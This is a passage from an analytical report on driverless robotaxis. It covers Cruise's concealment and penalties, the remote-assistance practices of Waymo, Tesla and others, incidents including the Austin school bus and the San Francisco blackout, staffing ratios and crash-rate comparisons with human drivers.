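Vogt resigned that month. By January 2024, 11 employees involved in the briefings had left, and Cruise had cut 24% of its workforce. Cruise offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle a case over its incomplete disclosures, and the commission eventually approved a $112,500 settlement. In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully, according to *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order* (Chapman, 2024).

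Together with the criminal fine, these penalties come to about $2.1 million. At the $2.00 a mile used earlier for a safety driver's wages, Cruise would have saved that much in about a million driverless miles, and it had driven more than five million. The fines alone would hardly have discouraged a company from removing its drivers. Losing the permits was far more expensive, because Cruise still had to pay for its engineers and cars but could no longer run the service that was supposed to fund them.

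GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. It cited the cost of expanding and an increasingly competitive market, and said it would concentrate on automation for privately owned cars. GM did not cite the crash, but the crash had probably made both problems worse, because Cruise had by then gone more than a year without a driverless service while Waymo expanded.

### The missing driver or the software?

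The missing safety driver and the bad software both help explain why the car dragged the woman, since either a safety driver or the software update would probably have kept it still. One reading of the crash blames her injuries on Cruise's removal of the driver. Another blames them on the software, and blames concealment for the company's ruin.

In a supervised car, the safety driver decides whether to move after a crash. Once Cruise removed the driver, it had to either leave the car in the road until someone had assessed the scene or program it to clear the lane by itself. Cruise programmed its cars to move after collisions that the software rated as less severe. Koopman suspects that public criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic influenced this choice. He has no direct evidence, but San Francisco officials had complained about the blocked traffic throughout the summer of 2023.

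Cruise could have prevented the dragging without a safety driver by having the car stay put after any collision. The crash therefore doesn't show that removing the driver made the dragging inevitable, but it does support the narrower criticism that Cruise removed the driver before its software could do one of the driver's jobs. Koopman agrees that the removal was premature and adds that business and publicity seem to have motivated it. His evidence is the string of earlier incidents in which Cruise's cars obstructed emergency crews, which is a reason to doubt that the cars were ready but weak evidence of motive. The $1.35 billion that Cruise stood to receive from SoftBank is better evidence of motive.

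The concealment came after the woman was injured, but it prolonged the risk to other people. On October 3, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and West decided against it, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". The cars stayed on the road for another three weeks with the same collision software, and for part of that time the DMV didn't have the video it needed to judge them.

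Even if Vogt was right that this sequence of events was rare, a safety driver can deal with rare events that the engineers never planned for. The software update came only after this one had happened. In the messages that Luu reproduces, Fenrick complained that the DMV seemed to expect Cruise's cars to predict that another driver would hit someone and to brake in time. She and a colleague called this an "insane hypothetical", although another driver had hit someone in front of a Cruise car the night before.

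## What can a remote assistant do for a driverless car?

Cruise's remote staff connected too late to stop the car from dragging the woman. Remote assistance works better when the car can wait for an answer, such as when it meets a blocked lane or a confusing signal. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and Waymo sent one of the most detailed replies.

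### From question to answer

A Waymo car might come up behind a truck when its ADS can't determine whether the truck is waiting in traffic or parked. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the ADS requests advice from remote assistance when more context might help, even if it could confidently continue without it. Waymo's system then finds an available assistant who is certified for that type of request. For some requests, the assistant only has to say whether the car is clean or empty, while harder ones require a path around an obstacle.

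The automated driving system (ADS) stays in control while waiting for a remote assistant's answer, whether the car is moving or stopped. Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. For the rest, the assistant reviews the scene, sends an answer or a suggested path, and returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

On average, a remote assistant takes "a matter of seconds" to answer. In five seconds, a car at 30 mph travels 220 feet, so the ADS has to deal with anything urgent by itself. Waymo says its assistants don't watch cars continuously for signs of trouble, and that it doesn't expect them to help avoid collisions.

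The ADS checks the assistant's advice against what the sensors show and can reject or delay it. In one example from the letter, an assistant suggested a route, but the ADS had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. The car waited for the road to clear and backed up to make space. The assistant then proposed merging back into the road, and the car did so.

Waymo judges assistants on whether their answers are correct and how quickly they handle requests. Judging speed could encourage hasty answers, although Waymo also takes assistants off live work after a mistake until they have retrained.

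### How much does the delay matter?

Data takes a median of about 150 milliseconds to travel each way between a Waymo car and an assistant at one of its US centers, and about 250 milliseconds if the assistant is in the Philippines, where about half of them work. The difference adds only about a fifth of a second to a round trip, and the assistant needs several seconds to look and respond. A car that can safely wait those seconds can almost always wait a fifth of a second more, although *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, treats the longer delay as a safety risk.

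Delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance, because the remote driver is steering from video that shows where the car was a moment ago. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance.

The companies differ in their delays and in how much authority they give remote staff:

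| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a specialist team can also make a stopped car creep forward | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it forward or back and, as a last resort, drive it | Not published |
| Zoox | Assess a scene and suggest a path | Up to 333 ms |
| Motional | Approve or change the car's plan, or tell it to stop | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
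| May Mobility | Approve or suggest maneuvers, including some outside the car's usual limits | 100 to 140 ms, up to 500 ms |
| Nuro | Give limited advice in a set format | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Not published |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets remote staff take over the driving on public roads. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

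If Tesla's delay matched Waymo's in the US, a car at 10 mph would travel more than four feet between the camera recording an obstacle and the remote worker's command arriving. A worker who took a second to react would add another 15 feet. Tesla says it checks the connection quality first, but it gave Markey no figures for the delay.

Remote driving can also prevent harm. Tesla says it lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or first responder. That could have helped in San Francisco, where driverless cars had blocked emergency vehicles.

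Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It does have a creep tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained US worker can prompt the car to move a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Some commands fall between advice and driving. Shi and colleagues use the term "remote intervention" for cases where a worker overrides the automated driving system without continuously steering the car, for example by ordering it to stop. Such a command could prevent harm, but only if the worker first notices that something is wrong.

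### The school bus in Austin

A Waymo car in Austin, Texas, wrongly passed a stopped school bus because it followed a remote assistant's advice. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, the bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

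A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

The Waymo car was one of six vehicles that passed the bus. The other five presumably had human drivers, so the Waymo car did no worse than they did, although it had been doing better until the assistant answered.

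Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driver's license and whether the assistant saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The assistant worked in Michigan, so this case is poor evidence against Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines. A slow connection seems an unlikely cause, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant got it wrong.

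Markey's office also asks why the car followed the advice, when every company claims that its ADS would ignore dangerous instructions. This is probably because an ADS can check some kinds of advice much better than others. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But if the ADS requests help because it can't determine whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for overruling the assistant's answer.

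*All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) describes a similar mistake in San Francisco, where a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection and was involved in a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way, but nobody was seriously hurt.

Waymo could reduce this risk by requiring two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus or enters an intersection when the ADS is unsure about the light. That would take more staff time and make some cars wait longer, but a longer wait is usually acceptable for a car that has already stopped for a school bus.

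The Austin school district had reported other Waymo cars passing its buses since the start of the school year. In December 2025, a month before the crossing on East Oltorf Street, Waymo told NHTSA it was recalling the software in 3,067 cars to fix the problem. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another case on March 25, 2026. The assistant's mistake explains the East Oltorf Street incident, but not necessarily the others.

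Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often assistants give bad advice. Motional told Markey that its remote staff had never contributed to a crash or near miss. Waymo treated its list of such incidents as confidential, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo's Californian data count stops for remote assistance but don't show what help the car requested or whether the assistant's answer was right.

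### Tesla's remote-driving crashes

Tesla's remote staff have crashed cars while driving them. Details of the early cases became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its federal crash reports.

In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took control, sped up, turned left and drove over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

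Another safety monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation in January 2026. The remote operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph, scraping a fender and a tire. In the crash report, NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), Tesla entered "None" as the type of driver and recorded the ADS as engaged. Those entries alone would suggest that the software had hit the barricade.

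The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, with no passenger in the car. The car had stopped on a dead-end street, and a remote operator was trying to get it out when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026). Electrek found that this was the first time Tesla had listed a remote driver in the report's driver field.

By late November, the count had reached five crashes. Brad Munchen's newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) found that in four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 described such a crash.

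This comparison shows the risk of allowing remote driving, but it doesn't show that Waymo's remote staff make fewer mistakes. Waymo and Zoox don't let their remote staff drive the cars, so they would be unlikely to report a crash that happened while a remote driver was in control. If an assistant's bad advice led to a crash, Munchen's count would leave it out because the automated driving system (ADS) was still driving.

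Tesla's crash reports can't show how often remote interventions succeed, because a successful one doesn't produce a report. This is why every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. Five crashes would be a terrible record in 20 attempts but a fairly good one in 20,000, and Tesla hasn't published the number of attempts.

The first three crashes suggest that remote driving is hard even at low speed. The cars hit a fence, a barricade and a stump, all stationary, and someone in the driver's seat should have been able to avoid at least the fence and barricade easily. Koopman lists handicaps of driving remotely, including poor video at night, no sense of where sounds come from and no feel for bumps. Tesla's 10 mph limit makes crashes less severe, but a car at that speed can still badly hurt a pedestrian.

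### Who is responsible for the advice?

The companies say their software is always in charge, so remote assistants don't have a driver's responsibility for safety. Guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, supports this view. It distinguishes remote assistance from driving and states that assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions". In 2025, Waymo had an outside company, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote program against this guidance. Waymo says the auditors examined training and practices and checked that the work counted as assistance. The audit is useful, but it doesn't establish how often assistants are wrong.

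Part of the companies' argument is sound. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that if an assistant fails to answer one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should pull off the freeway or make another safe maneuver by itself. A vehicle that can do this reliably doesn't depend on its assistants to stay safe.

But a wrong answer from a remote assistant can still make a vehicle dangerous, even if it would have been safe with no answer. The Waymo car in Austin was waiting safely for the school bus until the assistant told it, in effect, that it could go.

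Markey's office concludes that remote assistants have significant power over the cars. Koopman makes the argument more precisely in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, written as part of a collaboration with the journalist Junko Yoshida. Asking an assistant is useful only if the answer can change what the car does, and an assistant with that influence has a safety role.

Koopman argues that if a remote assistant's bad answer leads to dangerous driving, it makes no difference why the ADS requested help. This anticipates the objection a company could make that its ADS often requests help only as a precaution. The argument seems right for questions about traffic lights and school buses, though it hardly applies to questions about litter on the back seat.

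Koopman and Yoshida think the choice between "driver" and "assistant" is too simple, and they propose six roles instead. A person can do each of them on site or remotely:

| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least part of the driving | A Tesla worker driving a stuck car remotely |
| Supervisor | Watches the car and intervenes without waiting for a request | A safety driver |
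| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan | The assistant asked about the school bus |
| Responder | Deals with an open-ended problem, such as a crash | Waymo's Event Response Team |
| Standby | Stays alert and ready to take on another role | An assistant waiting for the next request |
| Maintainer | Keeps the car in working order | A technician at a depot |

A supervisor has to notice danger without being prompted, while a decider only has to take reasonable care in answering the question at hand. An assistant who wrongly says that a bus has no active signals has failed in the decider's duty, even though nobody expected the assistant to drive the car or watch it continuously.

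Koopman warns against blaming workers alone for mistakes that poor procedures or a badly designed system made likely. After the Tempe crash, the safety driver was the only person criminally charged. A remote assistant could end up in a similar position with even less control over the car.

Koopman also rejects the idea that a computer can be responsible, because it isn't a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care. He wants the remote assistant and their employer to be held responsible for how the assistant does the job, and he doesn't want an injured pedestrian to have to work out whether the assistant or the software was at fault. This is better than blaming the assistant alone, because the company chooses the questions, screens, training and time allowed for an answer.

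MITRE (2025), an American nonprofit research organization, recommends treating remote assistance as safety-critical until companies have enough evidence that it doesn't introduce safety risks. This puts the burden of proof on the companies, which is reasonable when they hold the data. French law already requires anyone who intervenes remotely to have authorization and a driving license for that category of vehicle, according to DGITM (2024), part of the French transport ministry.

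### Which of the safety driver's jobs can remote staff do?

Remote staff can make many of the decisions a safety driver would make, provided the car recognizes the problem and can safely wait for an answer. They may decide better than a tired safety driver, since they can concentrate on one question and then take a break. But if they give a wrong answer, there is no one in the driver's seat to correct it.

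Remote assistants can do some of the work after a crash. A Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The NTSB reports that a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police came.

A remote worker can't look under the car. Waymo says its cars will pull over after a collision even if no remote worker has confirmed the collision. The car in Santa Monica didn't move until it got directions, but Waymo doesn't explain in its letter how a car makes sure that nobody is underneath before it moves.

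Remote staff can move some stuck cars, slowly, but if neither advice nor remote control works, someone has to go to the car.

Remote assistance can't replace a safety driver who brakes for a pedestrian the software has missed. Even after an alert, the assistant has to stop what they were doing, understand the scene and choose a response. Koopman thinks this might take 45 seconds or a minute when a dangerous situation is already developing. By then the car has usually crashed or avoided the crash.

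Often there is no alert, because the car hasn't recognized the danger. Koopman's examples include robotaxis from two companies that drove into wet concrete.

Companies also have a reason to make their cars request help less often, because each request takes staff time. Waymo says better software has substantially reduced its requests per mile. That may well be true, but requests would also fall if the software more often failed to recognize when it needed help. Outsiders could tell the difference only if Waymo published both how often its cars requested help and how often they made a mistake without requesting it.

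## How much human attention does each car get?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per assistant. If the assistants worked without a pause and divided their time equally among the cars, each car would get 84 seconds of attention an hour.

Mileage is a better guide than fleet size, which overstates how many cars might need help because some are always parked or charging. With 70 assistants on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 hours of their time a week, so its cars drive about 340 miles for each assistant hour. A car with a safety driver covers 10 to 20 miles in an hour. Per mile, Waymo's cars therefore get at most between a 17th and a 34th of the human time they would get with safety drivers.

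At 10 to 20 mph, 4 million miles a week would keep an average of about 1,200 to 2,400 cars on the road. Each of the 70 assistants would then have 17 to 34 moving cars, leaving 106 to 212 seconds of attention per car each hour. The real amount is lower, because assistants spend some time waiting for requests and the 70 include the Event Response Team, which has other duties.

The 70 assistants are those on duty at any one time. Filling each post for 168 hours a week takes about four employees working 40 hours each, so Waymo probably needs around 300 assistants in total. They are a fairly small part of the staff who support the fleet, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey. The rest include mechanics, electricians and the people who prepare cars for passengers.

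### Cruise's figures and China's rule

Confusing remote assistants with support staff made Cruise look worse than it was. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car and that workers intervened to help a car every 2.5 to 5 miles. *Robotaxi Economics* (DSHR's Blog, 2023) combined these figures and concluded that Cruise's "remote drivers" would cost more than the drivers they replaced.

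But Cruise had only one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to a spokesperson's statement to CNBC quoted in Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. Staffing that ratio around the clock takes only 0.2 to 0.3 employees per car, so at least four-fifths of the 1.5 workers per car were probably doing other work.

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied to the Times on the forum Hacker News that Cruise's cars were in a remote assistance session 2% to 4% of the time, and that this was already too low for further reductions to save much money. According to Teslarati, he also objected that the Times had counted every session a car started, including many that ended before a human looked.

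Cruise's numbers are consistent with each other. An assistant covering 15 cars, each in session 2% of the time, would be busy 30% of the time. With 20 cars, each in session 4% of the time, the assistant would be busy 80% of the time. Cruise said that a car started a session every four to five miles, which at 15 mph is every 16 to 20 minutes. A session would therefore have lasted roughly 20 to 50 seconds, about long enough to look at a blocked lane and suggest a way around it.

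China's Ministry of Transport set a much stricter ratio in trial guidelines dated November 2023. Driverless taxis can have remote safety officers instead of someone on board if local authorities agree, but a company needs at least one officer for every three cars, according to Global Times. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) and had not found a final version when it published the translation.

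| Arrangement | Cars per person | Most attention each car could get per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | 1 | 60 minutes |
| Chinese trial guidelines, 2023 | No more than 3 | At least 20 minutes |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15 to 20 | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Waymo, February 2026, estimated cars on the road | 17 to 34 | 1.8 to 3.5 minutes |
| Waymo, February 2026, whole fleet | 43 | 1.4 minutes |

Waymo's ratio of 43 is more than twice Cruise's, but much of the gap may come from counting parked cars. If Cruise counted only cars on the road, the two companies could have been quite close.

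Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty to cover 3,000 cars at the Chinese ratio. At $30 an hour, the wage in the earlier cost example, they would cost about $263 million a year, compared with $18 million for 70 people. Someone responsible for three cars can keep looking at each of them and might notice a car blocking an ambulance before it requests help, but would still miss most hazards that develop within two seconds.

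### How many assistants does a fleet need?

A ratio means little without knowing how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. The average number of assistants who are busy is:

busy assistants = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

If a hypothetical fleet has 3,000 cars on the road, and each makes one request an hour that takes an assistant one minute, the fleet creates 3,000 minutes of work an hour. That keeps 50 assistants busy.

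The company needs more than 50 assistants on duty because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, Erlang C, the standard formula for staffing call centers, predicts that with 55 assistants on duty, nearly four in ten requests would wait, usually for about 12 seconds. With 70, only about one in 200 would wait. So 70 assistants could promptly answer requests from 3,000 cars on an ordinary day.

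If each car instead made ten requests an hour, the work would keep 500 assistants busy, but there are still only 70, and together they can answer 70 requests a minute. If every car has to stop until it gets an answer, the fleet would settle at about 420 cars driving, because 420 cars that each request help every six minutes produce the 70 requests a minute that the assistants can handle. The other 2,580 would be standing still, and a typical request would take 37 minutes.

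The 70 assistants were enough in the first case because the cars needed help at different times. A shared pool of staff is efficient when requests are spread out like this, but it can fail when something affects many cars at once. With 43 cars per assistant, some cars have to wait whenever more than one in 43 needs an answer at the same time. Half of the 1,000 officers required by the Chinese ratio could have handled the tenfold surge.

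### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an assistant before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and was still adapting them to its current scale.

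Waymo (2026) described the afternoon in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were out by noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to assistants rose far above normal. Assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, totaling at least 53 hours. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

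Cars in one city could overload all of Waymo's remote assistants. Suppose half of the 829 cars were on the road at 5 p.m., each requested confirmation every five minutes, and each answer took an assistant one minute. That would keep 83 assistants busy, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. The real request rate is not public, so this rough calculation shows only that an overload could easily have happened.

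The delays also affected the emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) combines the agency's own records with those of the police, the fire department and the 911 center. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

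According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline. The hotline was the emergency services' quickest way to get a car moved, and it slowed when they most needed it.

Some of the problems began before the assistants were overloaded. The first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge, and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Waymo had also had six months' warning that its staff could be hard to reach in a crisis. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to its hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, and the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

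The streets didn't clear immediately after Waymo suspended its service. The city counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday, and the reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after rides had stopped.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That fits the evidence fairly well, since the cars could usually cross a dark intersection. Waymo had expanded its fleet but kept a procedure that could make hundreds of cars wait for the same few people.

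The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith described another problem for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. A jam can therefore increase the work per request as well as the number of requests, so the staffing formula probably understates how bad a surge can get.

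Safety drivers would have avoided this failure. Each of the 829 cars would have had its own person to judge the intersection, so a problem in one car would not have taken attention away from another.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there request fewer confirmations. Both measures should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a wildfire could lead cars to send requests that the engineers haven't prepared for. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

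Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a more general safeguard in its letter to Markey. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if they have too much to do. This helps only if the cars can get off the road before the queue builds up.

### Does a higher ratio mean less oversight?

Waymo's fix for blackouts reduces the human attention given to each intersection where the traffic lights are out. Whether this makes the cars more dangerous depends on how often remote assistants had been telling them to wait, which Waymo hasn't published. If the assistants almost always told the cars to go ahead, skipping the requests adds very little risk. But if an assistant would have told the car to wait in one case out of a hundred, every thousand skipped requests would include ten crossings that a human would have stopped.

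The same uncertainty applies to the assistance ratio as a whole. When a company goes from 20 cars per assistant to 40, a critic can say that each car gets half as much human attention, and the company can reply that its software needs half as much help. By the staffing formula, if each car makes half as many requests, the same staff can look after twice as many cars and answer each request as quickly and carefully as before.

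The companies offer some evidence for this second reading. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and going around things. This shows that the mix of requests has changed, but the share could also have fallen because the cars started requesting more help with other problems.

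In the public Californian data that Hubbard analyzed, cited earlier, however, Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. This is limited evidence against improvement, because six months is a short period and the cars were also moving into new areas.

Saving money is a weak explanation for a rise in cars per assistant at this level. In the earlier cost example, going from 20 to 43 saves only about five cents a mile, and Vogt likewise said Cruise had little to gain from reducing assistance further.

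Better software reduces the number of remote assistants a company needs on an ordinary day, so the company can cut staff without making anyone wait longer. But if a disaster produces as many requests as before, fewer people can answer them. A higher ratio of cars to assistants can therefore be harmless for months and then leave hundreds of cars stuck in one evening.

How often Waymo's cars get help can't be determined from published figures. If its assistants were always busy and took 30 seconds per answer, they could answer a request for every 2.8 miles driven, about as often as the Times reported for Cruise. If the cars got help only at the stops in the Californian count, they would get it about every 200 miles. The true figure could be almost anywhere in between.

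Several figures that the companies keep private would narrow this down:

| Undisclosed figure | If the software needs less help | If oversight is getting thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile | Fall | Stay level, or fall because engineers set the cars to request help less often |
| Time until an assistant answers, including the worst cases | Stays level or falls | Rises |
| Time an assistant spends on each answer | Stays about level for similar questions | Falls |
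| Mistakes per mile that a car makes without requesting help | Stay level or fall | Rise |

The last row best distinguishes the two readings. It is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to find the mistakes in recordings of drives where the car reported no problem.

None of the seven companies would tell Senator Markey's office how often its remote staff help the cars. May Mobility said the numbers were not comparable between companies and could mislead people. Waymo called the numbers trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the raw number of requests is not material, because the car resolves the vast majority before an assistant answers. That is a fair objection to publishing the raw number, but Waymo could publish the number of requests that assistants answer.

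Some of the secrecy is hard to justify. Waymo's letter lists its ratio of assistants to cars as confidential but also gives both numbers, 70 assistants and 3,000 cars. Two weeks later, Waymo declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio. The company may be protecting more detailed figures, such as how many assistants are on duty at a given hour, which would reveal more about its spare staffing than a worldwide average does.

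Waymo has previously released data it first withheld. On January 9, 2026, it refused to tell the Public Utilities Commission how many cars had stalled in the power cut, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it voluntarily disclosed the 1,593 stops, but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential in future. The commission receives more detailed reports, but San Francisco can't see them, so the city has to plan for the next disaster without knowing where the cars stopped or for how long.

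## Are driverless robotaxis safer than human drivers?

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and a list of the crashes it counts. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and 82% fewer that caused any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

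Waymo produced both figures itself. Researchers working for insurers used a different method and found a smaller but still large safety advantage. The size of the advantage depends heavily on which human drivers the cars are compared with.

### How the comparison works

Multiplying the human crash rate by the miles robotaxis have driven gives the number of crashes we would expect human drivers to have over the same distance. The hard part is finding a human crash rate for comparable driving.

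Human drivers' crash rates vary a lot by city. In Waymo's benchmark, they have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo calculates the benchmark from police crash records and traffic data in the counties it serves, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages.

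A fair comparison also has to count crashes of similar severity. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while few drivers report a scratched bumper to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo's main comparisons leave out most of these minor collisions by counting only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

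Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, its cars would show 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably slightly understate its cars' safety.

Finally, the human rate has to be based on crashed vehicles, not crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with that number would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

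### Waymo's results through June 2026

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
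| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

The ranges, calculated from Waymo's counts, show how much chance could have affected each result. They understate the real uncertainty because they leave out any error in the human benchmark.

Only three crashes fall in the most serious group, and that number could be too low because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. But even if ten cases were missing, the total would be 13 crashes, 78% fewer than the expected 58.

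Much of the improvement comes from intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. Rear-end collisions were only 48% below expectations, at 88 instead of 169, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. This makes sense because better software can stop a robotaxi from running a red light but can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

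The results have also been stable. Jang cites an earlier study by Waymo's researchers that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles.

### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Teoh and colleagues started with the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes on private property and cases where a human was driving, which left 736 crashes across all companies.

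The three researchers then read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They automatically counted any crash in which an airbag had gone off. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, even with doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of those.

Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The cars' rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. The human average weights each city by how much people drive there. Weighting by Waymo's miles instead barely changes the reduction, to 67%.

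The results varied much more between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles. With one crash fewer, its rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

The San Francisco result depends mainly on which benchmark is used for human drivers. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself, where crashes are more common. After correction for unreported crashes, the study's human injury rates are close to Waymo's benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is about 3.6 times as high as the study's rate.

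This matters because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts. Using the IIHS's regional rate there instead would lower the estimated overall reduction in injury crashes through June 2026 from 82% to about 71%. The regional rate is probably too low for a fleet that drives so much in the city center, so a better estimate would probably be above 71%.

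The IIHS method requires no guess about how many crashes people fail to report, but requires many judgments about short descriptions written by the companies. It also relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. Waymo would have had to overstate them about threefold for a 68% reduction to appear where none existed.

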